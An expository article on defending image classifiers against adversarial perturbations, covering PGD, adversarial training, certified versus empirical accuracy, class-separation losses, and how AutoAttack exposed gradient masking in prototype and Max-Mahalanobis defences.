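# Randomised smoothing and restricted hidden spaces as defences against adversarial perturbations

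## Small perturbations, attacks and two ways to measure robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. In image classification, a change too faint for a person to see can make a model label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the correct label despite such changes. Researchers have tried many ways to make classifiers robust, including restricting the network's internal representation of an image and classifying many noisy copies of the image (randomised smoothing).

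Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace research on adversarial perturbations to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues, studying the problem as one of security, showed that an attacker could evade several kinds of classifier by perturbing the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the perturbed inputs adversarial examples.

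### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in a long list of numbers, the pixel values, and returns one score for each class it has learned. A neural network gets from the pixels to the scores in layers. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁, adds a vector b₁, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on:

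h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, scores = W_L h_(L−1) + b_L

Each h is a hidden representation, also called the features, which is the vector of activations that a layer produces for this input. The last layer turns the final features into class scores, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model favours a wrong class.

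An attacker adds a vector δ to the image x. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if δ is small and the model classifies x correctly but gives x + δ a different class. To change the class, δ must eliminate the margin, which a tiny δ can do only if the layers amplify it.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found such a change that was hard to see. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

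Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain how small perturbations can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, moving it by ε·m·n in total. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 1. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε·m·√n, or 0.01, which is a hundred times less. This calculation is exact for a linear model but only suggestive for a deep network, which behaves linearly only near a given input, if at all. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying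 ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, judged that a full understanding was still out of reach.

### What the attacker may know and change

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker wants the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and has full knowledge of its weights, architecture and defence (the white-box setting). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends the white-box assumption, even though real attackers often know less. It follows a principle that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. The defender may still keep some things secret, such as random noise drawn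 afresh for every query, as long as the attacker knows the noise distribution.

Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks, which testers design for the specific defence they are evaluating. Researchers developed existing attacks against earlier defences, so those attacks can fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness. A common reason is gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer lead the attack to adversarial examples, even though these are as plentiful as before.

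What the attacker can do is usually a matter of size. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm says how to measure it. The two norms that matter most are these:

- The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length: square every pixel's change, add up the squares and take the root.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.

If an attacker changes a three-pixel image from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), the perturbation is (3, −4, 0). Its ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 and its ℓ∞ norm is 4. The set of all images within ε of the original is called a ball, though it is round only in the ℓ2 norm. For a two-pixel image, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. With a budget of ε = 4, the perturbation above is within the ℓ∞ ball but outside the ℓ2 ball, so a budget must specify its norm. Converting between norms depends on the number of pixels.

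Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on this scale, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 of the original brightness steps, or 1000 pixels by 8 steps each. An attacker can therefore add either one conspicuous dot or a faint pattern across much of the picture within the same radius.

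*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses perturbation budgets that have become customary. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Perturbations this small should not change a picture's true label.

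A real attacker doesn't have to stay within a norm ball and could instead rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object in it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-ball threat model is highly limited. They argue that it is still worth keeping because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

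### Projected gradient descent

In training, the engineer holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A white-box attacker can run the same machinery the other way round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels to raise the loss. One pass backwards through the network gives the gradient, which tells the attacker for each pixel whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in the direction of those signs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for a version with many smaller steps, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. In the ℓ∞ norm its update rule is

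δ ← P( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)) )

where L is the loss, y the true label, α the step size and P the projection back into the ball. The attack runs as follows.

1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with a slight influence moves as far as one with a strong influence.
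4. Project. If a pixel's total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
5. Check the prediction. If it is wrong, the attack has succeeded; otherwise return to step 2 until the allotted number of steps runs out.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2, measured in brightness steps. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign, its total change grows from zero to 2, 4, 6 and then 8, where the projection stops it from growing further. If the sign then flips, the change drops back to 6. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ whenever it grows longer than ε.

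Undefended networks are easy to attack. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps per image to fool a standard ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255. Against defended models, some attacks succeed only after thousands of steps, and the usual advice is to run at least a thousand. Doldo and colleagues noticed that on images that resist the attack, δ often returns to a point it has already visited. With a fixed step size, PGD then repeats the same steps, so the tester can stop early. This shows that this run of PGD will never succeed, but the ball may still contain an adversarial example.

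Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiment cannot rule out a rare, isolated point with a much higher loss, and it has little bearing on models with misleading gradients. Testers therefore run other attacks alongside PGD, often using AutoAttack, a standard set of four.

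### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacker's images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the worst perturbation of an image within the budget, while the defender solves the outer minimisation to find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little damage. For each batch of training images, the engineer runs a few steps of PGD on each image, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. With seven PGD steps, each update takes roughly eight passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

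Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut by showing that the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Its assumptions do not quite hold for networks with ReLU layers, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. Because PGD is approximate, the method offers no guarantee. Brau and colleagues note that training on the perturbations an attack finds minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the true loss may be higher.

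Adversarial training is nonetheless the standard empirical baseline for new defences. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper on attacks with guarantees, credits it with the strongest empirical robustness of any approach. However, in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that adversarially trained models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinary models of the same architecture, depending on the dataset and budget.

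### Empirical and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers want to know true robust accuracy, but they cannot compute it for networks of useful size. Each image has far too many possible perturbations within the budget to try them all, and Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore bound true robust accuracy from above and below.

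Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. Certified accuracy comes from proofs. For some models one can compute a certified radius, a distance around an input within which the prediction provably cannot change, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. For one fixed model, budget and norm,

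certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The left-hand inequality holds because a correct prediction with a large enough certified radius stays correct under every perturbation in the ball, so the image also counts towards true robust accuracy. The right-hand inequality holds because an image that is classified correctly under every perturbation in the ball is also classified correctly under the few that an attack tries.

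Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. PGD finds adversarial examples for 28 of the 90, which leaves an empirical robust accuracy of 62%. A certification method proves that 41 of the 90 are stable across the full perturbation budget, so certified accuracy is 41%. True robust accuracy lies between 41% and 62%. The remaining 21 images are undecided, perhaps because the attack was too weak to break them or the proof technique too coarse to cover them. If a better attack then breaks 9 of the 21 and a sharper proof covers 6 of the other 12, the bounds narrow to 47% and 53%, even though the model has not changed.

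Empirical robust accuracy therefore depends on the attacks available when the test is run, as Mangal and colleagues stress, whereas a valid certificate also covers attacks not yet invented. Some certificates hold only with a high stated probability, such as 99.9%, and the left-hand inequality then has the same small risk of being wrong. Attacks remain useful even on certified models, because an adversarial example inside a supposedly certified radius usually indicates a bug. The ordering applies only within a single model, so the certified accuracy of one model can exceed the empirical robust accuracy of another.

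Defences that restrict hidden representations train the network to keep the features of different classes far apart, make its activations sparse, or limit how much the features change when the input changes. These restrictions are meant to prevent a small change in the pixels from moving a panda's features into the region that the last layer classifies as gibbon.

Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to many copies of an image, uses an ordinary classifier to label each copy, and returns the most frequent label. A small change to the image can only slightly change how often each label appears, so a large enough lead for the most frequent label yields a certified radius.

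## Training hidden layers to keep classes apart

An ordinarily trained network places the features of different classes close together. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues argued that this is the main reason small perturbations succeed. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is low whenever the correct class's score is much higher than the others, and it has no term for separating the features of different classes. Mustafa and colleagues added such a term and applied it at several depths of the network.

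Centre loss, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2016 for face recognition, inspired this method of training hidden layers. Centre loss is half the squared distance between an image's features and the current centre of its class. Minimising it makes each class compact but does not keep the classes apart. If engineers train with centre loss alone, the features and the centres can all shrink to zero, which brings the loss to zero but leaves the classifier useless. They therefore combine it with cross-entropy.

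### The prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues gave each class a prototype, a point in feature space that the network learns along with its weights. For an image with features f and true class y, their prototype conformity loss is

‖f − p_y‖ − 1/(k − 1) · Σ_(j≠y) ( ‖f − p_j‖ + ‖p_y − p_j‖ )

where k is the number of classes, p_j is the prototype of class j, and all distances are Euclidean. Training lowers this quantity, so each part of it moves something:

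- ‖f − p_y‖ is the distance from the features to their own prototype. Lowering it pulls the image towards the rest of its class.
- ‖f − p_j‖, averaged over the other classes, has a minus sign, so training pushes the features away from the other prototypes.
- ‖p_y − p_j‖ also has a minus sign and pushes the prototypes away from each other.

Suppose two classes have prototypes (0, 0) and (10, 0), and an image of the first class has features (1, 0). The features are 1 from their own prototype and 9 from the other, and the prototypes are 10 apart, so the loss is 1 − (9 + 10) = −18. If the features were at (4, 0), the loss would be worse, at 4 − (6 + 10) = −12. With the features at (1, 0), moving the second prototype to (20, 0) would improve the loss to 1 − (19 + 20) = −38.

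The network can assign a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Mustafa and colleagues found that an ordinary output layer did equally well, and they used one in their main experiments.

Their network for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-110, a standard image classifier about 110 layers deep. They applied the loss at three places in its later part. An intermediate layer produces a large grid of numbers, so a small auxiliary branch condenses the grid into a shorter vector, and the loss is computed on that vector with its own set of prototypes. The branches carry the training signal straight to the middle of the network. They trained the network for 200 passes through the data with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 with the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype conformity losses.

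### Testing the two propositions

Two propositions about the set of features an attacker can reach support the method. This set, which Mustafa and colleagues call the adversarial polytope, contains the features of x + δ for every δ within the budget. In Proposition 1, they state that reducing the overlap, measured by volume, between the polytopes of images from different classes lowers the attacker's success.

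If an attacker can perturb a panda and a gibbon to the same features, any classifier that uses those features must get at least one of them wrong. The attacker needs only one such point, so a smaller overlap can be just as harmful as a larger one. The volume of the overlap also depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature in a two-dimensional space cuts the overlapping area to a quarter, but no prediction changes if the next layer doubles its weights to compensate.

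Let λ be the greatest distance from the centre of a reachable set to its outer edge, and let m be the distance between the two closest samples of different classes. According to Proposition 2, if m > 2λ, the classifier has a decision boundary that is guaranteed to be robust within the perturbation budget.

The condition keeps the reachable sets apart, so some boundary must separate them, but the nearest-prototype rule may use a different one. Take the prototypes (0, 0) and (10, 0) again, with one image of the first class at (4, 0) and one of the second at (9, 0). Then m = 5, and the condition holds with λ = 2. The attacker can still move the first image's features to (6, 0), which is closer to the wrong prototype.

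More seriously, the loss increases m without restraining λ, as a calculation not in the paper shows. If the features and prototypes of the earlier example are multiplied by 10, the prototypes become (0, 0) and (100, 0), the features become (10, 0), and the loss falls from −18 to 10 − (90 + 100) = −180. The loss has improved tenfold, but every image is still nearest to the same prototype as before.

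A network can increase the margin m tenfold by multiplying the weights and biases of its last feature layer by 10. If it also divides the output layer's weights by 10, cross-entropy stays the same and every image, clean or perturbed, keeps its label, so every adversarial example still works. λ grows tenfold along with m. If m was 8 and λ was 5, the condition failed because m was less than 2λ, and it still fails when m is 80 and λ is 50. The promised margin therefore gives no protection unless something also limits how far a perturbation can spread the features.

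Because of this scaling objection, a large distance in feature space is not by itself evidence of robustness. The loss may still be useful, since training may separate the classes without changing λ, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, make the same point about prototype classifiers in general. Under the nearest-prototype rule, the classification stays correct if the features move less than half the difference between their distances to the nearest wrong prototype and to the right one, which is (9 − 1)/2 = 4 in the example. If the network stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the image itself is safe within a radius of 4/L. After the multiplication by 10, the radius is still the same, at 40/(10L). Khan and colleagues point out that without a bound on L, an arbitrarily small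 change to the input could produce an arbitrarily large one in the features. Methods that bound L directly are a separate family of defences.

### The original results on CIFAR-10

Mustafa and colleagues attacked their models with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255. The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | One gradient step | PGD, 10 steps |
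|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.80 | 21.4 | 0.01 |
| With prototype conformity loss | 90.45 | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| With the loss and adversarial training | 91.89 | 74.9 | 46.7 |

Stronger attacks later reduced these figures, so they are now of historical interest, though they looked impressive at the time. The loss alone raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to 27.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than half a point. It did not match adversarial training. At a budget of 0.02, Mustafa and colleagues measured 39.3% for their loss alone, 48.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and 58.5% for the two combined.

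The results should be treated with caution for two reasons. Each PGD step was a tenth of the budget, so ten steps could move an unchanged pixel by the full ε only if they all went in the same direction. Adding adversarial training also raised clean accuracy from 90.45% to 91.89%, whereas it usually lowers it by several points.

In an ablation, Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at different stages of the five-stage network and found that it helped more at later stages. With the loss on the first stage alone, accuracy under PGD stayed at 0.01% and clean accuracy fell to 74.3%. Applying it to stages two to five, one at a time, gave 8.0%, 10.5%, 11.9% and 13.6% under PGD. Applying it to the last two stages together gave 20.7%, and to the last three, 27.2%. They concluded that early layers cannot yet separate the classes, so forcing them to do so is only harmful.

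They also tested an attacker who knows about the prototypes. The standard attack raises only the cross-entropy, so they ran another that raised the sum of both losses. Accuracy fell from 27.2% to 27.09% without adversarial training, and from 46.7% to 44.75% with it. This suggests that the choice of loss was not making the standard attack much weaker. The result is little help in judging whether ten steps were enough.

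Finally, they made three checks for gradient masking:

- Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one. They did, leaving 27.2% against 67.7%.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model. PGD images made on a different network, a VGG-19, left accuracy at 76.4%, far above the white-box figure.
- Larger budgets should do more harm. Accuracy fell steadily as ε grew, and went to zero without a limit.

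A model that fails one of these checks probably has misleading gradients. Passing all three is weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, because poor gradients can slow an attack without stopping it. A ten-step attack would then still succeed more often than a one-step attack, and a white-box attack would still succeed more often than images made to fool another network, even though a longer attack could do much better.

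### Fixing the class centres in advance

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, started from earlier theory showing that a robust classifier can need far more training images than an ordinary one. Because collecting more images is expensive, they used a training loss to pack the features of the existing images more densely. They hoped each point would then have enough neighbours of its own class for the network to learn a reliable prediction around it.

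Cross-entropy works against this, they argued, because it depends only on the differences between class scores. Images with very different features can have the same loss, and features can often lower the loss further by drifting outwards. The points of a class end up scattered. Pang and colleagues therefore dropped cross-entropy and trained with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss,

½ ‖f − μ_y‖²

which looks exactly like centre loss. The difference is that the centres μ are fixed before training starts and never move. All of them have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and they point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Two centres sit at the ends of a line segment, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96° and the distance about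 14.9.

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) introduced this arrangement in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*. For classes that follow Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance, they linked the distance between class centres to the expected distance from an example to its nearest adversarial counterpart, so spreading the centres out is the natural choice.

With fixed centres, the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking all the features to zero, as it can with centre loss, or by inflating its margins, as it can with the prototype conformity loss. The loss trains the network to place a clean image of a panda at the panda centre, but it does not constrain where the features move when an attack perturbs the image.

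Pang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a version of PGD that attacked their loss, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. After 50 untargeted steps, accuracy was 3.6% with cross-entropy, 4.3% with centre loss and 24.8% with the new loss. When they replaced the evenly spread centres with random ones of the same length, accuracy fell to 18.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from gathering features around fixed points, and a smaller part from spacing those points well. Clean accuracy with the new loss was 92.7%, about the same as with cross-entropy.

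The number of steps made a large difference for the new loss, which appeared to keep 36.0% with 10 steps instead of 50. An adversarially trained model fell only from 55.4% at 10 steps to 53.9% at 50. Pang and colleagues ran up to 200 steps and found little further decline, but the comparison shows that a ten-step test can greatly overstate the robustness of this kind of defence.

They also tried SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs on many slightly altered inputs. Accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then 37% as they raised the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 4,096 and then 8,192. This brought accuracy closer to the white-box results, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

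At a budget of 16/255, however, the model still classified 17.5% of images correctly under the 50-step untargeted attack, but only 13.4% under the targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so at full strength it would fool the model on at least as many images as the targeted one. The untargeted attack evidently missed some adversarial examples.

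The loss helped less when added to adversarial training. On models trained against untargeted PGD, it raised accuracy under the 50-step attack at 8/255 from 53.9% to 55.0%.

### What neural collapse shows about separation

Compact, well-separated classes are not enough for robustness, since many ordinary networks develop them and remain vulnerable. When training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on the training images, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. The class means also spread out to equal lengths and equal, maximal angles. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse in 2020. Pang and colleagues imposed the same geometry by hand, and the early work on neural collapse suggested that it would protect against attacks.

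Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested that suggestion in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 until the classes had collapsed, then perturbed the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, which reduced accuracy to zero. The attack moved the features past the space between classes and close to the direction of another class's mean, although the means were about 96° apart. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the arrangement.

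This experiment supports the scaling objection, since a faint perturbation still crossed the gap between classes when that gap was as wide as the geometry allows. The result concerns the training images, where collapse occurs. Ordinary networks show much less collapse on test images, so the arrangement is even less reliable there.

Su and colleagues found the same arrangement in adversarially trained networks, for both clean and perturbed training images, though the perturbed images were more loosely clustered. But TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed version, produced robust networks with no collapse. Maximal separation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

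Su and colleagues built simple classifiers from the class means at each layer of an ordinary network and tested them on adversarial images that had fooled the whole network. The classifiers built on early layers still labelled about 40% of these images correctly. An attack aimed at the early layers would probably succeed more often, since these images were made to fool the final output. But the result suggests that much of the damage builds up as the image passes through the network, where a loss on the final features cannot easily prevent it.

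### Separation methods since 2025

Researchers continue to propose separation losses, now often as additions to adversarial training. In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) find each training image's nearest neighbour from another class and aim to remove whatever the image's score vector has in common with the neighbour's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their ResNet-18 kept 49.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. This was higher than the 47.49% for MART, the adversarial training method they built on, but lower than the 49.37% for TRADES and 50.50% for squeeze training. On CIFAR-100, their method had the highest accuracy at 26.31%, half a point ahead of the next.

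It is doubtful that separation explains these gains. The published correction is

z′ = z − λ (⟨z, n⟩ / ‖z‖²) z

where ⟨z, n⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors and λ is now the strength of the correction. What it subtracts is a multiple of z itself, not of n. Take z = (3, 1), n = (1, 3) and λ = 1. Removing the part of z that lies along n would give (2.4, −0.8), which has a new direction. The published formula gives (1.2, 0.4), which is z made shorter. Singh and colleagues argue that the correction lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can move per unit of movement in the input. But it shrinks the margin by the same factor. They also set λ to 0.001, so for a neighbour with scores similar to the image's own, the correction changes them by about a tenth of a percent.

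*Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) divides the features into blocks, one for each class. With 500 features and ten classes, each class has 50 features, and the loss penalises activation of the other 450 by images of that class. A corollary on "certified robustness" gives a distance τ within which no perturbation can change the prediction. The proof adds the perturbation to the features, though, not the image. Multiplying the features by 10 makes τ ten times larger without changing the classifier's decisions, so τ is not a certified radius for changes to the image's pixels. *3D-ANC* (2025) applies the geometry of neural collapse to recognising three-dimensional point clouds, also to separate the class centres.

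Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the output layer of a ResNet-34 with a rule based on Euclidean distance to class centres, without changing the spacing between classes. Even without adversarial training, the distance rule kept high accuracy under very small perturbations that ruined the ordinary classifier's accuracy. This appears to conflict with Mustafa and colleagues' finding that the two rules did equally well, although they had trained their features around prototypes from the start.

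Wang's explanation is that a given shift in the features usually changes a distance by a smaller proportion than it changes an ordinary class score. This lower sensitivity also makes the distance rule worse at telling similar classes apart. The analysis assumes that the features shift equally far under both rules, so it too does not show how far an attacker can move them.

To get the benefits of both, Wang added a distance-based module to adversarially trained models. The module blends long-run class centres with temporary ones computed from the ordinary classifier's predictions on the current batch of images. Those predictions switch abruptly between classes, which gives gradient attacks little useful gradient information, and Wang warns that a standard test would greatly overstate the module's robustness. Wang therefore also tested it with adversarial examples made on substitute models,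 including the original classifier without the module.

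## How hidden-space defences fared against stronger attacks

In 2020, two groups retested published defences with stronger attacks, and several defences that restrict hidden representations lost almost all their reported robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on over 50 models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) designed a separate attack for each of thirteen defences. Nearly all the papers proposing those defences had already reported adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence with simpler ones.

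### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The tester must choose PGD's settings, above all the step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning.

The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its first steps are twice the perturbation budget ε, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising and the last checkpoint did not halve the step size. After halving, it returns to the best point it has found. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the step size can shrink from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and so on, which gradually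 narrows the search from broad to local.

The first attack uses APGD to raise the cross-entropy loss, but it can fail because of rounding. The model turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If the correct class leads every other class by 200 points, each wrong class gets a probability of about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). Networks usually run in single precision, which rounds a number that small to zero. Each term in the gradient of the cross-entropy is weighted either by the probability of a wrong class or by the difference between 1 and the probability of the correct class. All these weights round to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

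A large lead like this does not necessarily come from robustness. Multiplying all the scores by 20 turns a lead of 10 points into a lead of 200 without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found a model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD on cross-entropy achieved little. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

The second attack therefore runs APGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (logits are class scores):

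DLR = −( z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 20 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive when the model misclassifies the input. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

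The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and it succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves the input towards it. FAB uses gradients of the scores, so the rounding problem with cross-entropy does not affect it.

Square Attack, the fourth attack in AutoAttack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, checks the model's scores, and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

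An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. The attacks often succeed on different images, so the combined accuracy can be lower than under the best single attack. For 48 of the 49 models tested without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

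### The prototype and Max-Mahalanobis models

Those eight included Mustafa and colleagues' prototype model and Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis model. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each model still classified correctly in Croce and Hein's tests, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last row shows the robustness they list as originally reported.

| Attack | Prototype loss | Max-Mahalanobis loss | Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) |
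|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.16 | 93.52 | 80.89 | 87.14 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 8.16 | 89.48 | 57.07 | 44.75 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1.13 | 0.00 | 43.50 | 44.28 |
| FAB | 0.71 | 0.00 | 44.06 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 33.91 | 35.82 | 49.73 | 53.10 |
| All four | 0.28 | 0.00 | 43.48 | 44.04 |
| Listed as reported | 32.32 | 31.4 | 55.0 | 47.04 |

Under attack, the prototype model correctly classified 28 of the 10,000 test images, and the Max-Mahalanobis model correctly classified none. Although both models separated the classes in feature space, nearly every image still had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. The scaling objection to the prototype loss had allowed for this result.

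The listed figure of 32.32% for the prototype model matches neither result in the original paper, which gives 27.2% under PGD without adversarial training and 46.7% with it. In their code repository, Mustafa and colleagues list a model trained with the prototype loss but without adversarial training, which had 89.55% clean accuracy and 31.10% under PGD. Croce and Hein probably tested a model of this kind, since theirs was a publicly available ResNet-110 with 89.16% clean accuracy. The drop in accuracy is about the same whether the starting figure is 27%, 31% or 32%, but the result does not cover the adversarially trained version, for which Mustafa and colleagues had claimed the most robustness.

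### How misleading gradients escaped the original checks

Both models showed gradient masking, but for different reasons. The prototype model's loss was hard to maximise by gradient ascent. Croce and Hein attacked it with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, using 100 steps and five restarts, and varied only the step size. The model's accuracy under attack was 17.04% with steps of ε/10, 13.79% with steps of ε/4 and 4.39% with steps of 2ε.

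A step of 2ε always takes a pixel to one end of its range, so the attack moves only between corners of the ball. This works poorly on a smooth loss. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, it was slightly weaker than small steps, leaving 46.46% accuracy instead of 44.93%. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search, which works better than ordinary gradient methods when a defence has made the loss unsuitable for them. On the prototype model, small steps apparently got stuck at local peaks in the loss where the label was still correct. Mustafa and colleagues had run PGD for only ten steps.

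Their three checks for gradient masking could not have revealed this. White-box attacks still beat black-box attacks when Croce and Hein used much stronger versions of both: the white-box FAB attack left 0.71% and the black-box Square Attack left 33.91%. Attacking the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype loss did not help either, because that attack also ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding loss terms to an attack unless it needs them. Here, the simpler changes to the step size and number of steps were what mattered.

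Attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis model faced a smoother optimisation problem, but cross-entropy was the wrong loss to use. Attacks with that loss left 89.48% of images correctly classified, four points below clean accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD on the plain difference between the best wrong score and the correct score, accuracy fell below 2% at each of the three step sizes.

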